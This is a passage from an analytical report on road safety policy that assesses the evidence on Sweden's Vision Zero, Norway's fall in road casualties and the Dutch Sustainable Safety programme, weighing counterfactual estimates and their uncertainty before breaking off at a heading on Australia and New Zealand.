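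The ordinary method predicted Sweden's deaths poorly because Sweden's roads were already so safe before 1997 that no average of the other countries could match them. A synthetic Sweden made from more dangerous countries has too many deaths even before the policy, so the real Sweden looks better than it should afterwards. The method's typical error of 2.88 is also twice the size of the effect it found. Of the three estimates, only the one from this method, which predicts Sweden worst, suggests that Vision Zero reduced deaths.

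The augmented method starts with the ordinary weights and uses a regression to correct the remaining mismatch. This correction reduces the error by about two thirds and allows the counterfactual to be safer than any of the comparison countries. But it can also produce impossible, negative death rates.

The Poisson model solves this by working with the logarithm of the death rate. It also treats each year's deaths as a partly random count, so one unlucky year in a country with few deaths has less influence on the weights. Bonander and colleagues drew 32,000 plausible sets of underlying death rates from the model and recalculated the weights for each. This cut the error further but barely changed the estimated effect. Almost all the change from −1.39 to 0.25 came from allowing the synthetic Sweden to be as safe as the real one.

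Because a model that predicts three years well may predict nineteen years badly, Bonander and colleagues tested the method on the comparison countries over nineteen-year periods and used the errors to set the width of the interval for Sweden. Leaving out the tests on Croatia, which might have distorted the result, made practically no difference. Allowing for larger unexplained swings in death rates widened the interval to between −4.92 and 2.09.

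### How large an effect remains possible

These effects are hard to judge without at least a rough figure for Sweden's average death rate. Sweden had 8.5 deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres in 2000 and 3.5 in 2010, and the midpoint is 6. If we assume vehicles carried 1.5 people on average, that makes 4 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres.

The interval from −3.56 to 1.96 runs from −89% to +49% of Sweden's actual rate of 4. These percentages overstate the possible benefit, because a policy's effect is normally given as a percentage of the rate without the policy. At the favourable end, the rate without Vision Zero would have been 4 + 3.56 = 7.56, so the policy would have cut deaths by 47%. At the unfavourable end, the rate would have been 4 − 1.96 = 2.04, so the policy would have almost doubled deaths. The central estimate is an increase in deaths of about 7%.

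The 47% figure does not depend much on the assumption about passengers. It would be 50% if Sweden's average rate were 3.5, and 44% if it were 4.5. With the wider interval from the sensitivity test, the largest possible cut is about 55%.

Sweden had roughly 430 road deaths a year in this period, based on the midpoint of the 2000 and 2010 figures. The main interval therefore ranges from about 380 deaths prevented each year to about 210 caused. Nobody has a plausible account of how median barriers and lower speed limits could have doubled road deaths, so the unfavourable end mostly shows how little the comparison can establish. The favourable end is more plausible, though it also deserves some scepticism.

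The two studies share a lead researcher, a treated country and much of their approach, so they are not independent confirmations of each other. The second mainly adds a better fit and a more careful account of the uncertainty.

### Similar measures in other countries

Both studies compare Sweden with European countries that were also trying to reduce road deaths. Excluding Britain, Norway and the Netherlands removes the clearest cases of a similar policy, but the remaining countries are still not strictly untreated. If Finland prevents deaths by lowering a speed limit or installing a camera, the synthetic Sweden has fewer deaths, which makes the Swedish policy look less effective. The EU's near-zero goal, set in 2011, also covered the EU members in the pool for the last five years of the data.

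The comparison therefore estimates what Vision Zero added to ordinary European road safety policy, so an effect near zero is compatible with barriers and cameras that work very well. Evaluations of single Swedish measures estimate the effect of each measure alone, and favourable results from them would not contradict the national studies. If a barrier cut deaths by three quarters on roads that account for a tenth of the national total, national deaths would fall by 7.5%, far too little for either study to detect.

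But this defence weakens the case for Vision Zero's goal and philosophy. If other countries achieved the same fall without adopting Vision Zero, neither was necessary for the fall, even if the measures were. Supporters who claim that the Swedish approach is superior need to show that Sweden did better than its neighbours, and the better-fitting models do not show this.

### Safer cars

Better cars reduced deaths in both Sweden and the comparison countries. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, is one of the most successful examples. In a meta-analysis, af Wahlberg and Dorn (2024) found large average effects, although the results varied a great deal between studies. Comparing countries rightly excludes improvements that reach all of them at the same time, because those improvements would have come without Vision Zero.

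The comparison with Finland underestimates the effect of Swedish policy if that policy also made cars safer elsewhere. Trafikverket's *A long tradition of systematic traffic safety work*, a timeline of Swedish measures, lists Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, under 1997, the same year as Vision Zero. If Swedish pressure led manufacturers to build safer cars for the whole European market, Finnish drivers benefited too, and subtracting Finland's improvement from Sweden's removes part of the policy's effect. This spillover was probably not very large, since Sweden is a small market and many other countries wanted safer cars.

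The comparison could also overstate Vision Zero's effect. Cars do not improve at the same pace everywhere, and if Swedes replaced their old cars faster than other Europeans for reasons unrelated to the policy, the resulting safety gains would be counted as part of its effect. The true effect would then be lower than the estimate, even if the estimate were near zero.

### A policy that arrived slowly

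Synthetic control needs a starting date, and Vision Zero has no clear one. Bonander's code dates the policy from 1996 and the 2026 study from 1997. Very little changed on the roads soon after either date.

Sweden opened its first 2+1 road in 1998, but Trafikverket's timeline lists tougher penalties for speeding only under 2006, speed cameras under 2007, and new speed limits and management by objectives under 2008. Ten of the nineteen years in the 2026 average were over before the entry for cameras. If the policy had no effect in 1997 and its effect then grew steadily to a 40% cut in 2015, the average cut over the whole period would be about 20%, which is well inside both intervals.

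If this explanation is right, Sweden's rate should have fallen below the counterfactual in the later years. Those years are the hardest to interpret, partly because the financial crisis affected some countries more than others. Sweden also excluded suicides from 2010, which lowers its recorded rate by less than 0.1 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres when averaged over the whole period. More recent data would not obviously strengthen the case for the policy, because Swedish deaths have fallen slowly since 2010.

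### A low starting rate

Sweden's defenders can also argue that it had less room to improve. By 1997 it had already taken many of the cheap, effective measures. A country where few people wear seat belts can cut deaths quickly by getting more people to wear them, but Sweden had already done that. On this view, Sweden did well to cut deaths as fast as more dangerous countries did.

The argument has some merit. If country B's death rate falls from 20 to 10 while Sweden's falls from 8 to 4, both have halved, but B's has fallen by 10 and Sweden's by only 4. The Poisson model deals with this by using logarithms, so that equal percentage changes count as equal. Its estimate still depends on the assumption that, without Vision Zero, the pre-1997 relationship between Sweden and the other countries would have continued. If percentage cuts become harder as roads get safer, the synthetic Sweden improves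 too fast after 1997, and the estimate understates the policy's benefit.

Some evidence counts against a large bias of this kind. Sweden was already safer than the comparison countries for much of the time before 1997, and the Poisson model predicted its rate with an error of only 0.52 over three-year periods. If safe countries had already been improving more slowly, the model's many years of data would have reflected it. But improving further may have become harder later, and a three-year test would be unlikely to detect a slow change.

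### What the null result means for Sweden

Neither study supports the claim that Vision Zero halved Swedish road deaths. Both central estimates are of a slight increase in deaths relative to similar countries. A relative cut of about half lies outside the 2021 study's interval and at the edge of the 2026 study's main interval. The studies also do not show that Vision Zero failed, because they would probably have missed any effect of ordinary size.

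Vision Zero seems more likely to have had a moderate benefit than none, because Sweden introduced many measures, and their slow rollout and similar policies in other countries would have hidden much of their effect. The national comparison neither confirms nor refutes this judgement. For example, if Vision Zero had cut deaths by an average of 15%, it would have prevented about 75 deaths a year, or more than 1,400 between 1997 and 2015, and both studies would still have reported no detectable effect.

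## Norway and the causes of its fall in deaths

Norway has cut road deaths further than Sweden since 2000. In 2024 it had 16 deaths per million inhabitants, the lowest rate among the 32 countries monitored by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2025). Comparisons between countries could not establish how much Vision Zero contributed to Sweden's fall in deaths. Norwegian researchers have instead listed what changed on Norway's roads, estimated the effect of each change and calculated how much of the country's fall in deaths these changes explain.

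### The Norwegian version of Vision Zero

Norway officially adopted Vision Zero in 2001 and applies it to all kinds of transport. Every political party supports it, according to Elvik, Nævestad and colleagues (2023) in *Innovation and long-term planning in public policy*.

Road designers have somewhat less responsibility under Norwegian policy than under Swedish policy, which covers even deliberate rule-breaking. Nævestad, Hesjevoll and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Nullvisjonen og Safe System*, a review of 106 studies, that designers' responsibility in Norway seems to be limited to unintended mistakes. One possible reason is that Norway has many county roads with little traffic, and making all of them safe for drivers who deliberately speed may be unrealistic. The researchers also noted that the national action plan does not apply the Safe System explicitly or systematically, and they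 proposed making the Safe System official policy. Norway is therefore a less direct test of forgiving road design than its reputation suggests.

### Deaths since 2000

Norwegian road deaths peaked at 560 in 1970 and fell to 255 in 1996, but rose to 341 by 2000. Four years after Norway adopted Vision Zero, researchers still worried that progress had stalled, a concern Elvik examined in *Has progress in improving road safety come to a stop?* (2005). The concern proved premature, as deaths fell below 200 in 2011, for the first time in modern statistics, and below 100 in 2020. The European Commission's *Country Profile Norway* (2024) reports 80 deaths for 2021. The 2024 rate implies about 90 deaths in a population of roughly 5.5 million, so there has been little further progress since 2020.

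Nævestad, Sam and colleagues (2025), in *Safe system implementation in three African and three European countries*, put the fall in deaths from 2000 to 2020 at 73% and attribute it partly to the Safe System. These end years slightly exaggerate the fall, because deaths in 2000 were above the 1998 to 2001 average of 318 a year and the pandemic probably lowered the 2020 figure. Measured from 1996, when deaths were at a low, to 2021, the fall is still 69%.

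Norway's fall in road deaths is less exceptional over a longer period. Deaths have fallen by about 80% since around 1970 in many countries with high car ownership, according to *Why is it so difficult to explain the decline in traffic fatalities?* Norway's deaths fell by 86%, from 560 to 80.

### Plans and interim targets

Norway has published a road safety action plan every four years since 2002. Elvik and colleagues scored the first five plans against a checklist that covered targets, safety performance indicators, analysis of problems, choice of measures, the organisations involved and the division of responsibility. They also checked how many of the measures in each plan had evidence behind them.

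| Plan | Target for people killed or seriously injured | Quality score | Measures known to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2005 | None | 19.9 | 14.7% |
| 2006–2009 | None | 25.7 | 9.2% |
| 2010–2013 | 950 by 2014, 775 by 2020 | 33.9 | 11.2% |
| 2014–2017 | 600 by 2020, 500 by 2024 | 31.9 | 3.3% |
| 2018–2021 | 500 by 2024, 350 by 2030 | 45.0 | 5.1% |

The first plan had no numerical target because there was no political support for one. It had goals for its indicators, and the planners calculated that meeting all of them would prevent about 100 deaths a year by 2011. Average annual deaths fell from 318 in 1998–2001 to 211 in 2008–2011. The fall was about as large as forecast, but this does not show that the indicators improved as planned or caused the fall.

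Norway's first numerical targets were easy to meet. The plan for 2010–2013 used a baseline of 1,150 people killed or seriously injured, about the average for 2005 to 2008. The police recorded 922 in 2010, so Norway had already met the target for 2014. It met its first target for 2020 three years early. The revised target of 600 by 2020 was much harder, and the total was still 649 in 2021. Under the plan for 2022–2025, Norway aims for fewer than 50 deaths a year by 2030 and none by 2050.

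Elvik and colleagues found that plans with higher scores tended to coincide with larger falls in the number of people killed or seriously injured. They called the relationship noisy and warned against reading it as cause and effect. There are several reasons to agree with them:

- The comparison has only six data points, one of them from before the first plan.
- A curve fitted the points better than the straight line they used, but they rejected it because it implied that a good enough plan would increase injuries.
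- The score counts each indicator twice, once for being in the plan and once for having a numerical goal, so the number of indicators makes up more than half of every score.

The last column of the table also fits poorly with the idea that better plans saved lives, because proven measures made up a smaller share of the highest-scoring plan than of the lowest-scoring one. Most of the other measures had unknown effects and may still have reduced deaths. Elvik and colleagues suggest that the more systematic approach mattered more than the mix of measures, for instance by committing more organisations to the work. This is possible, but it cannot be tested with their data.

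### Estimating the effect of one factor

Elvik and Høye (2021) tried to explain the fall in the combined number of people killed or seriously injured from 2000 to 2019 in *Hva forklarer nedgangen i antall drepte eller hardt skadde i trafikken etter*, a report for the Norwegian Public Roads Administration. They fitted a trend line to the combined count so that unusually good or bad years would not distort the result. The line falls from 1,479 to 679, a drop of 54.1%. Separate trend lines show drops of 68.6% for deaths and 50.5% for serious injuries.

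For each factor, Elvik and Høye (2022) estimated in *Explaining the decline in fatal and serious injuries in Norway 2000-2019* what the count would have been in a given year without it. In 2010, for example, the trend value was 982, and they estimated that it would have been 1,059 without road treatments.

residual = 982 ÷ 1,059 = 0.927

The residual is the fraction of the count that remains with a factor in place. Road treatments reduced the 2010 count by 7.3%, or 77 people.

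Estimates like the 1,059 come from evaluations of individual measures. For example, one study found that rebuilding part of the E6 in south-eastern Norway as a motorway cut the number of people killed or seriously injured there by 75%, after correcting for long-term trends and regression to the mean. Elvik and Høye assumed the same effect for other new motorways and estimated that these roads prevented about 28 deaths and serious injuries in 2019. For the 364 km of smaller roads that had gained a median barrier, they assumed 65% lower risk and estimated that only about 11 were prevented, because these roads carried about 2% of the traffic.

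The evidence is weaker for smaller treatments, such as roundabouts, guardrails and lighting. Elvik and Høye had no detailed data on how many of these Norway installed after 2000, so they estimated the number from surveys made around 2000 or earlier.

### Combining the factors

Elvik and Høye combined the factors by multiplying their residuals, the proportion of the count that would remain if each factor acted alone. For example, residuals of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 correspond to reductions of 10%, 20% and 30%. Adding these reductions to get 60% would count some people twice, since someone saved by a lower speed cannot be saved again by a barrier. Elvik and Høye tried three assumptions about how much the factors overlap.

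| Assumption | Calculation | Combined reduction |
|---|---|---|
| The factors work independently | 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7) | 49.6% |
| The strongest factor weakens the others | 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7)^0.7 | 38.1% |
| The two strongest factors weaken the others | 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7)^(0.7 × 0.8) | 31.9% |

If the factors are independent, each one prevents its percentage of the deaths that would remain after the others. The exponents in the other two rows reduce the combined effect, especially when the strongest factors are very strong. This makes sense if, for example, a barrier prevents fewer deaths once traffic has slowed. But the exponents reflect assumed rather than measured overlap between the factors.

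### What explained the fall

Elvik and Høye preferred the middle assumption, under which the factors explain 59% of the fall. Without these factors, the count in 2019 would have been 1,149 instead of 679, a difference of 470 people out of a total fall of 800. The other two assumptions give 64% and 54%.

*Explaining the decline in killed and seriously injured road users in Norway* (Elvik, 2022) gives each factor's share of the explained part of the decline. The last column below divides the 470 people in the same proportions.

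| Factor | Share of the explained fall | People in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower mean speed | 22.2% | 104 |
| Road improvements | 21.2% | 100 |
| Safer cars | 16.5% | 78 |
| Lower risk among young and old car drivers | 11.3% | 53 |
| More seat belt use | 7.7% | 36 |
| Legislation and enforcement | 7.6% | 36 |
| Fewer injured children | 6.0% | 28 |
| Lower risk among young car passengers | 4.6% | 22 |
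| More bicycle helmet use | 2.8% | 13 |

No factor dominates. Even lower speed, the largest, explains only about 13% of the total fall.

The 59% also depends on the figure from which the reduction is measured. Traffic grew by 34% between 2000 and 2019, and Elvik and Høye estimated that this growth alone would have raised the count to 1,893. Measured from that figure, the total reduction is 1,214 people, and the listed factors explain 39% of it.

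### Design, enforcement, vehicles and behaviour

Some of the factors are easy to classify. Road improvements are mostly design, though Elvik and Høye included the lower speed limits of 2001, which required no rebuilding. The share attributed to vehicles reflects how quickly safety equipment spread. Cars with electronic stability control accounted for about 10% of the distance driven in 2000 and 89% in 2019, while the share with side airbags rose from 2% to 86%. The legislation and enforcement category covers speed cameras, legal limits for drugs and higher fines. Helmet use is behaviour, since helmets are voluntary in Norway.

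The increase in seat belt use is harder to classify as a change in behaviour or in vehicles. The law on wearing seat belts has not changed since 1988, which suggests a change in behaviour, but newer cars also remind people to buckle up. Elvik and Høye left these reminders out of the vehicle category to avoid counting the same benefit twice.

Lower speed is the most important factor that does not fit clearly into one category. Drivers slowed down on roads where the limit stayed the same, mainly after 2006. Elvik and Høye classed this as a change in behaviour, but thought higher fines might be one of the reasons for it. Enforcement's share of the explained fall is 7.6% if it caused none of this slowdown and nearly 30%, more than the share of road improvements, if it caused all of it. It is therefore unclear from the Norwegian figures whether design contributed more to the fall than enforcement.

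Norway also enforces its rules strictly. Science Norway's *Speed cameras save lives but are politically contentious* describes Norway's speed limits as among the lowest in Europe, with expensive penalties for exceeding them even slightly. It reported that the government nevertheless wanted higher limits and fewer cameras.

The three factors defined by age make up another 22% of the explained fall, but they are not really causes, because they show which age groups benefited most and not why. Car drivers aged 18 to 24 had 4.5 times the risk of those aged 25 to 74 in 2001, and 2.1 times the risk by 2018. Stability control, changes to driver training and penalty points on licences may all have helped young drivers, and better crash protection may have helped older ones. Children probably spend less time in traffic on their own than they used to. Without these three factors, the others explain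 only about 46% of the fall.

### Limits of the reconstruction

Elvik and Høye acknowledged these problems and called the results "educated guesses, at best". Nobody can observe how many people would have died in Norway without stability control or median barriers.

They considered estimating all the effects at once in a regression, but decided that the results could easily be completely misleading, because they had twenty years of data and more than ten possible explanations, most of which changed together. The range from 54% to 64% reflects only the choice of formula for combining the factors, so it is not a confidence interval. It doesn't include the uncertainty in the estimates themselves, such as the speed estimate, which multiplies three uncertain quantities. Elvik later gave a wider range of 43% to 74%.

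Missing data affect the ranking too. The study omits all treatments on municipal roads, the spread of 30 km/h zones, changes in drink-driving and improvements in emergency care. Design probably contributed more than the table shows, since two of these omissions concern roads and speed limits. More generally, Elvik and Høye (2022) warn in *Do we know why the number of traffic fatalities is declining?* that a factor's apparent importance depends heavily on how much information researchers have about it.

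Part of the fall in the combined count of deaths and serious injuries may reflect a change in reporting. The study uses police records, and the police recorded about 58% of serious injuries in 1990 but only 38% in 2017. Recorded serious injuries fell by 59% between those years, while estimates of the true number fell by 38%. The change in reporting could therefore account for some of the fall that the study leaves unexplained. It affects deaths much less, and they fell even faster than the combined count.

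### Evidence for the Safe System as a whole

The reconstruction estimates the effects of individual changes, but does not show whether Norway made them because of Vision Zero. Elvik and Nævestad (2023), in *Does empirical evidence support the effectiveness of the Safe System approach to road safety management?*, looked at the approach as a whole. They defined its key elements in simple operational terms so that they could compare them with changes in the number of people killed or seriously injured.

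The checklist for the action plans shows how this kind of conversion can work. For example, a plan scores one if it has a numerical target and zero if it does not. Nævestad and colleagues use a related list of twelve elements, including political commitment, secure funding, a named body responsible for each measure and yearly monitoring. These elements describe how well a country organises its safety work rather than how well its roads protect people who make mistakes.

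Elvik and Nævestad used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more from year to year than chance would predict. The results broadly matched what one would expect if the Safe System worked. In particular, the number of people killed or seriously injured fell considerably faster after 2001 than before.

They accepted that these models do not support a causal reading. They argued that finding a pattern that a theory predicts makes the theory more believable, especially if other researchers find the same pattern in other data. On this basis they judged it "highly likely" that the Safe System produced a larger improvement than Norway would otherwise have had.

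Crediting Vision Zero with Norway's faster fall in deaths seems too confident if the claim rests on the regressions alone. Norway adopted the policy just after several years with high numbers of deaths, so regression to the mean would predict some of the faster fall afterwards. Safer cars also became more common during the same years.

The evaluations of motorways and median barriers make it more credible that policy contributed to the fall in deaths, because they compare what happened on particular roads. But Norway might have built many of these roads without Vision Zero.

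## The Netherlands and Sustainable Safety

Norway's record left it unclear how much a country gains by redesigning its roads. The Netherlands is a better test, because between 1998 and 2007 it converted more than 70,000 km of ordinary streets and rural roads under one set of design rules. Road deaths fell quickly in that decade but have since risen, and the Dutch road mortality rate is now higher than it was ten years ago.

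Dutch road deaths peaked at 3,264 in 1972 and then fell steeply, but the decline slowed in the late 1980s. The transport ministry asked SWOV, the national institute for road safety research, for a new approach. Koornstra and colleagues published it in 1992 as Sustainable Safety. They had considered calling it "inherently safe", an engineering term for designs that remove a hazard instead of controlling it, but thought this too technocratic to win support.

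### The design rules

Functionality means that every road serves one purpose. Through roads carry traffic quickly over long distances, access roads lead to homes and farms, and distributor roads connect the two. A residential street that doubles as a shortcut serves two purposes, so drivers in a hurry encounter children crossing the road.

Homogeneity means that road users who differ greatly in mass, speed or direction do not share space. Cyclists get their own path beside fast traffic, and a divider keeps opposing lanes apart. Where separation is impossible, traffic must move slowly enough for people to survive any collision.

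Predictability means that drivers can tell from the look of a road how to behave and what to expect from others. People make fewer mistakes when they act from habit than when they have to reason. But habits only help if similar roads look alike everywhere, and the Netherlands has hundreds of independent road authorities. The planners relied mainly on design manuals, rather than binding standards, to get these authorities to design roads consistently.

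In 2005, SWOV added the principles of forgiving design and road users' awareness of their own fitness to travel. Sustainable Safety's priorities differ slightly from those of Vision Zero. It aims first to prevent crashes and then to limit injuries where prevention fails, whereas Tingvall and Haworth were willing to accept more crashes if nobody suffered lasting harm.

### Rebuilding a street and a rural road

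When Dutch planners classify a straight residential street with a 50 km/h limit as an access road, they lower the limit to 30 km/h. Weijermars, Aarts and colleagues (2022) explain in *Sustainable Safety in the Netherlands* that engineers then pave the street with brick, narrow it and break up long straight stretches, adding humps where drivers might still speed. A diagonal barrier across a junction can force cars to turn, so drivers cannot use the street as a shortcut. The police concentrate on busy roads and do little or no enforcement on quiet 30 km/h streets, so the layout has to control speed by itself.

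It often had to do so without the full design. SWOV found that money sometimes ran short and that the law allowed a simpler layout. By the end of the decade, just over 70% of the 30 km/h streets had physical measures to slow traffic. Most of the others had no humps, and drivers there ran little risk of a fine.

Planners can turn a rural road with an 80 km/h limit, farm entrances and cyclists on the carriageway into an access road. The limit then falls to 60 km/h, and cyclists continue to share the road with cars. Weijermars and colleagues describe 60 km/h as a compromise, chosen instead of 40 to keep public and political support. The compromise is large because about half of pedestrians hit by a car at 60 km/h die.

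If the road becomes a distributor, it keeps its 80 km/h limit but needs a separate cycle path, a divider that is hard to cross and a verge without obstacles. Tractors and other slow motor vehicles must use other routes, and a roundabout can replace a crossroads. SWOV's ten-year assessment, *Tien jaar Duurzaam Veilig* (Weijermars and van Schagen, 2009), reported that only 10% of these distributors had such a divider and that two thirds were still open to slow motor vehicles.

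### What the programme did

National, provincial and local authorities signed an agreement on 24 actions in December 1997. The national government paid €110 million, half the cost of this start-up programme, according to Weijermars (2014) in *Sustainable Safety*. New regional police teams also greatly increased enforcement. Traffic fines under the main administrative law, excluding parking, rose from 4.4 million in 1998 to 11.7 million in 2007. The decade's results therefore reflect the combination of design and enforcement.

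Weijermars and van Schagen estimated how many deaths the main changes since 1998 prevented in a single year, either 2007 or 2008.

| Change | Deaths prevented in a year |
|---|---|
| 41,000 km of 30 km/h streets | 51 to 77 |
| 33,000 km of 60 km/h rural roads | 60 |
| Roundabouts built from 1999 to 2005 | 11 |
| Less drink-driving | 65 |
| More seat belt use | 55 |
| Airbags | 32 |
| Electronic stability control | 10 |

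The estimates for roads are the best evidence that the redesign worked, because they do not depend on a forecast of national deaths. By these estimates, converting about 600 km of road prevented one death a year. But the road lengths are uncertain, and SWOV's separate report on 30 km/h streets put their total at just over 30,000 km. Dutch policy contributed little to the two vehicle measures, since European rules and car makers were responsible for most of the improvement in cars.

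### How the counterfactual was made

Weijermars and van Schagen could not simply add up these effects, because they overlap, as the Norwegian factors did, and many measures had no estimate. Instead they compared the actual number of deaths in 2007 with the number they would have expected without the new measures:

expected deaths = risk per kilometre without the measures × kilometres travelled in 2007

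Deaths fell from 1,149 in 1998 to 791 in 2007, and fatality risk fell from 7.3 to 4.7 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres. The measures prevented just over 400 deaths in 2007 if risk for each form of transport would otherwise have stayed at its 1998 level, or almost 300 if it would have kept falling as it did from 1988 to 1997. *Ten years of Sustainable Safety in the Netherlands* (Weijermars and Wegman, 2011), the journal version, puts the number of deaths prevented at 300 to 400 in 2007, or 32% to 34% fewer deaths than expected, and at 1,600 to 1,700 over the decade.

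The constant-risk version overstates the effect of the measures because it assumes that, without them, Dutch roads and cars would have stopped getting safer in 1998. People travelled about 168 billion kilometres in 2007, so a rough calculation from the national totals gives about 1,230 deaths that year at the 1998 risk.

| Yearly fall in risk without the measures | Expected deaths in 2007 | Deaths prevented |
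|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,230 | 440 |
| 1% | 1,120 | 330 |
| 2% | 1,020 | 230 |
| 2.6% | 970 | 180 |
| 4% | 850 | 60 |

In a later summary, SWOV put the earlier trend at 2.6% a year, which gives about 180 deaths prevented rather than almost 300. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the assessment projected each form of transport separately and counted only police-registered deaths of people aged 12 and over. Separate projections may also give a higher number because they leave out any past gain from people switching to safer forms of transport.

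The reference period of 1988 to 1997 may also understate the country's normal progress, because it began during the slowdown that had prompted the new policy. Dutch road deaths fell by about 4% a year between 1972 and 1998, and at about the same rate from 1998 to 2007, measured between the first and last years. Comparing with the longer period is somewhat unfair to the programme, since 1972 was the worst year on record and the first seat belt and drink-driving laws brought one-off gains. But it makes the acceleration after 1998 look much less remarkable.

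SWOV was also assessing its own idea, and it did not use other countries as a comparison group. An estimate of roughly 200 to 300 deaths prevented in 2007 seems more defensible than 300 to 400, and safer cars prevented some of those.

### Benefits and costs

The measures cost about €530 million a year, with €350 million spent on roads, €100 million on enforcement, €70 million on vehicle equipment and €10 million on public information. Weijermars and van Schagen put the benefit-cost ratio at almost 4, and the journal version gives 3.6.

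Both figures assume that risk would have stayed constant without the programme. Assuming a 2.6% downward trend instead would reduce the ratio to about 1.5, if the benefits shrank in proportion to the deaths prevented. That is probably too low, because continuing the old policy would also have cost money, which should then be subtracted from the programme's cost. The analysis also left out travel time, on the assumption that side effects were mostly favourable. That assumption is doubtful because the programme lowered so many speed limits, although most drivers use the affected roads only at the start and end of a trip. The measures probably paid for themselves, but the fourfold return is an upper estimate.

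Weijermars and van Schagen attributed 185 of the 400 prevented deaths to road infrastructure, and 65 to 120 to enforcement and information. They had traced only 120 to 150 of those 185 to particular measures and assigned the rest by judgement. They also assumed that new infrastructure lasts thirty years and that enforcement works only in the year it takes place.

On these assumptions, ten years of road spending would prevent about 5,550 deaths at roughly €0.6 million each, compared with €0.9 million to €1.7 million per death prevented through enforcement and information. Counting only the 120 traced deaths raises the road figure to about €1 million, and discounting future benefits would raise it further. It is therefore unclear from the Dutch figures which approach was cheaper.

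### The reversal

Dutch road deaths kept falling after 2007, and in 2013 and 2014 they were the lowest in decades. SWOV was already pessimistic by then. Wegman (2013) told a London meeting that the country would probably miss its targets for 2020.

According to ETSC's *Ranking EU progress on road safety* (2026), Dutch road deaths in 2025 were 22% higher than in 2015 and 15% higher than in 2019. Population growth cannot explain all of the increase, because deaths per million inhabitants also rose. Malta is the only other country in the report with a higher mortality rate than in 2015, and its death counts are so small that they vary widely from year to year. ETSC's *A two-speed Europe on road safety* (2026) therefore calls the Netherlands the only sizeable European country where the mortality rate has risen.

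One bad year, 2025, makes the reversal look steeper than it was. Dutch road deaths rose by more than Lithuania's 11% from 2024 to 2025, so deaths in 2024 were at most about 4% higher than in 2019 and 10% higher than in 2015. But even without 2025, the Netherlands, which had been among the safest countries in the world, had made no progress for a decade.

### Explaining the rise

Cycling is the most obvious probable cause of the rise in casualties. The Dutch cycle more than people in almost any other country, the population is ageing, and electric bicycles let older people ride further and faster. Older people are also more easily injured, so a fall that bruises a 30-year-old can kill an 80-year-old. When SWOV revised Sustainable Safety in 2018, after the rise had begun, it gave new attention to older road users and to bicycle crashes that involve no motor vehicle.

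The ten-year assessment had already found signs of this problem. Although deaths fell by 31% between 1998 and 2007, hospital admissions after road crashes fell by only 2%, from 18,620 to 18,190. Admissions registered by the police fell faster, and the police are much more likely to record a crash if it involves a motor vehicle. Weijermars and van Schagen inferred that the measures had mainly prevented serious injuries in motor-vehicle crashes. Aarts (2023) described the fall in deaths in the same way in *Road Safety Thematic Report*.

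But a high level of cycling cannot explain a change by itself, because the Dutch also cycled a great deal while deaths were falling. The explanation must be that cyclists became older, faster or more numerous, and the hospital figures from before 2008 cannot show how much of the later rise these changes caused. The changes also did not make a rise inevitable. Denmark, another cycling country with an ageing population, cut road deaths by 32% between 2019 and 2025. Belgium cut them by 42% between 2015 and 2025, while some of its cities extended their 30 km/h zones and cycle paths and the government toughened penalties. Belgium had more room to improve, but its record still suggests that policy matters.

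Dutch policy had lost momentum long before deaths rose. A full second phase of Sustainable Safety was meant to follow the start-up programme in 2002, but parliament rejected the transport plan that contained it. The national government then handed more responsibility to provinces and municipalities, many of which lacked the money and staff to take over.

Lower investment explains stagnation better than it explains a rise in deaths. Roundabouts keep working after the building programme ends, and deaths continued to fall for about a decade after 2002. The country lost further improvements that might have offset new risks. Weijermars and van Schagen had already noted some of these risks between 1998 and 2007: more phone use by drivers, more vans and lorries, and larger differences in weight between cars.

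Weaker enforcement could raise deaths much faster, because enforcement works only as long as the police keep it up. If the Netherlands lost all the gains that the assessment credited to enforcement and information, it would have 65 to 120 more deaths a year. That would be a large part of the rise, but losing all the gains is unlikely, since cameras and seat belt habits would remain even if police patrols stopped. Most plausibly, the risks to cyclists grew while the country did too little to counter them, but the evidence does not show how much each contributed to the rise.

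### When the mix of traffic changes

Total road deaths can stay level or rise even while redesigned roads save lives. Suppose that 600 people a year die in crashes with motor vehicles and 100 in bicycle falls. If redesign cuts crash deaths to 400 while an ageing population and faster bicycles raise deaths from falls to 300, the total is still 700. The redesign saves 200 people a year but does not prevent deaths from falls.

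The original rules of Sustainable Safety dealt mainly with conflicts between road users. A separate cycle path protects a cyclist from a lorry, but not from a kerb, a bollard or loose gravel. Cyclists can also conflict with each other when electric bicycles share a narrow path with slower riders. Homogeneity depends on who uses the path, so a path that met the homogeneity rule in 1998 may later break it without any change to its layout.

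Dutch planners had faced a similar problem with mopeds, which were too fast for cycle paths. Under the start-up programme, they moved mopeds onto the carriageway of 50 km/h roads. That solution would work badly for most electric bicycles, because older riders would have to mix with cars. SWOV's 2018 revision instead calls for wide, skid-resistant cycle paths without obstacles or sharp edges, which means rebuilding paths that were already considered safe.

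## Australia and New Zealand after adopting the Safe System

Australia and New Zealand adopted the Safe System in writing but rebuilt much less of their road networks than the Netherlands did, and their road death rates are still more than twice Sweden's. Critics can say that the approach failed there, while supporters reply that neither country really put it into practice.

### Victoria before the Safe System

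Australia's steepest falls in road deaths came before it adopted the Safe System. Mooren and Grzebieta (2009) write in *Road manslaughter—or just the cost of progress?* that deaths rose quickly after the Second World War until seat belt and helmet laws in 1970 and 1971 began to curb the trend. They attribute some of the most dramatic reductions ever seen to random breath testing, which spread across the country in the early 1980s and allows police to stop and test drivers without suspecting them of drinking.

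The state of Victoria started random breath testing in 1976 and greatly expanded it in 1989, with large police buses at the roadside and heavy advertising. At about the same time, it began a large speed camera programme. Deaths fell by 49% in three years, from 776 in 1989 to 396 in 1992, a larger drop than Sweden's sudden fall before 2010.

Enforcement explains only part of the drop. Victoria had about 700 road deaths in each of the two years before 1989, so 1989 was unusually bad and some of the drop was a return to normal. A recession also reduced travel. But deaths still fell 43% from the earlier level of 700, and the gains lasted. TAC's *Road Safety Statistics December 2025*, a bulletin from the state's road injury insurer, records 290 deaths in 2025. Victoria's population has grown by more than half since 1992, so its road death rate per person has more than halved.

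### Two national strategies

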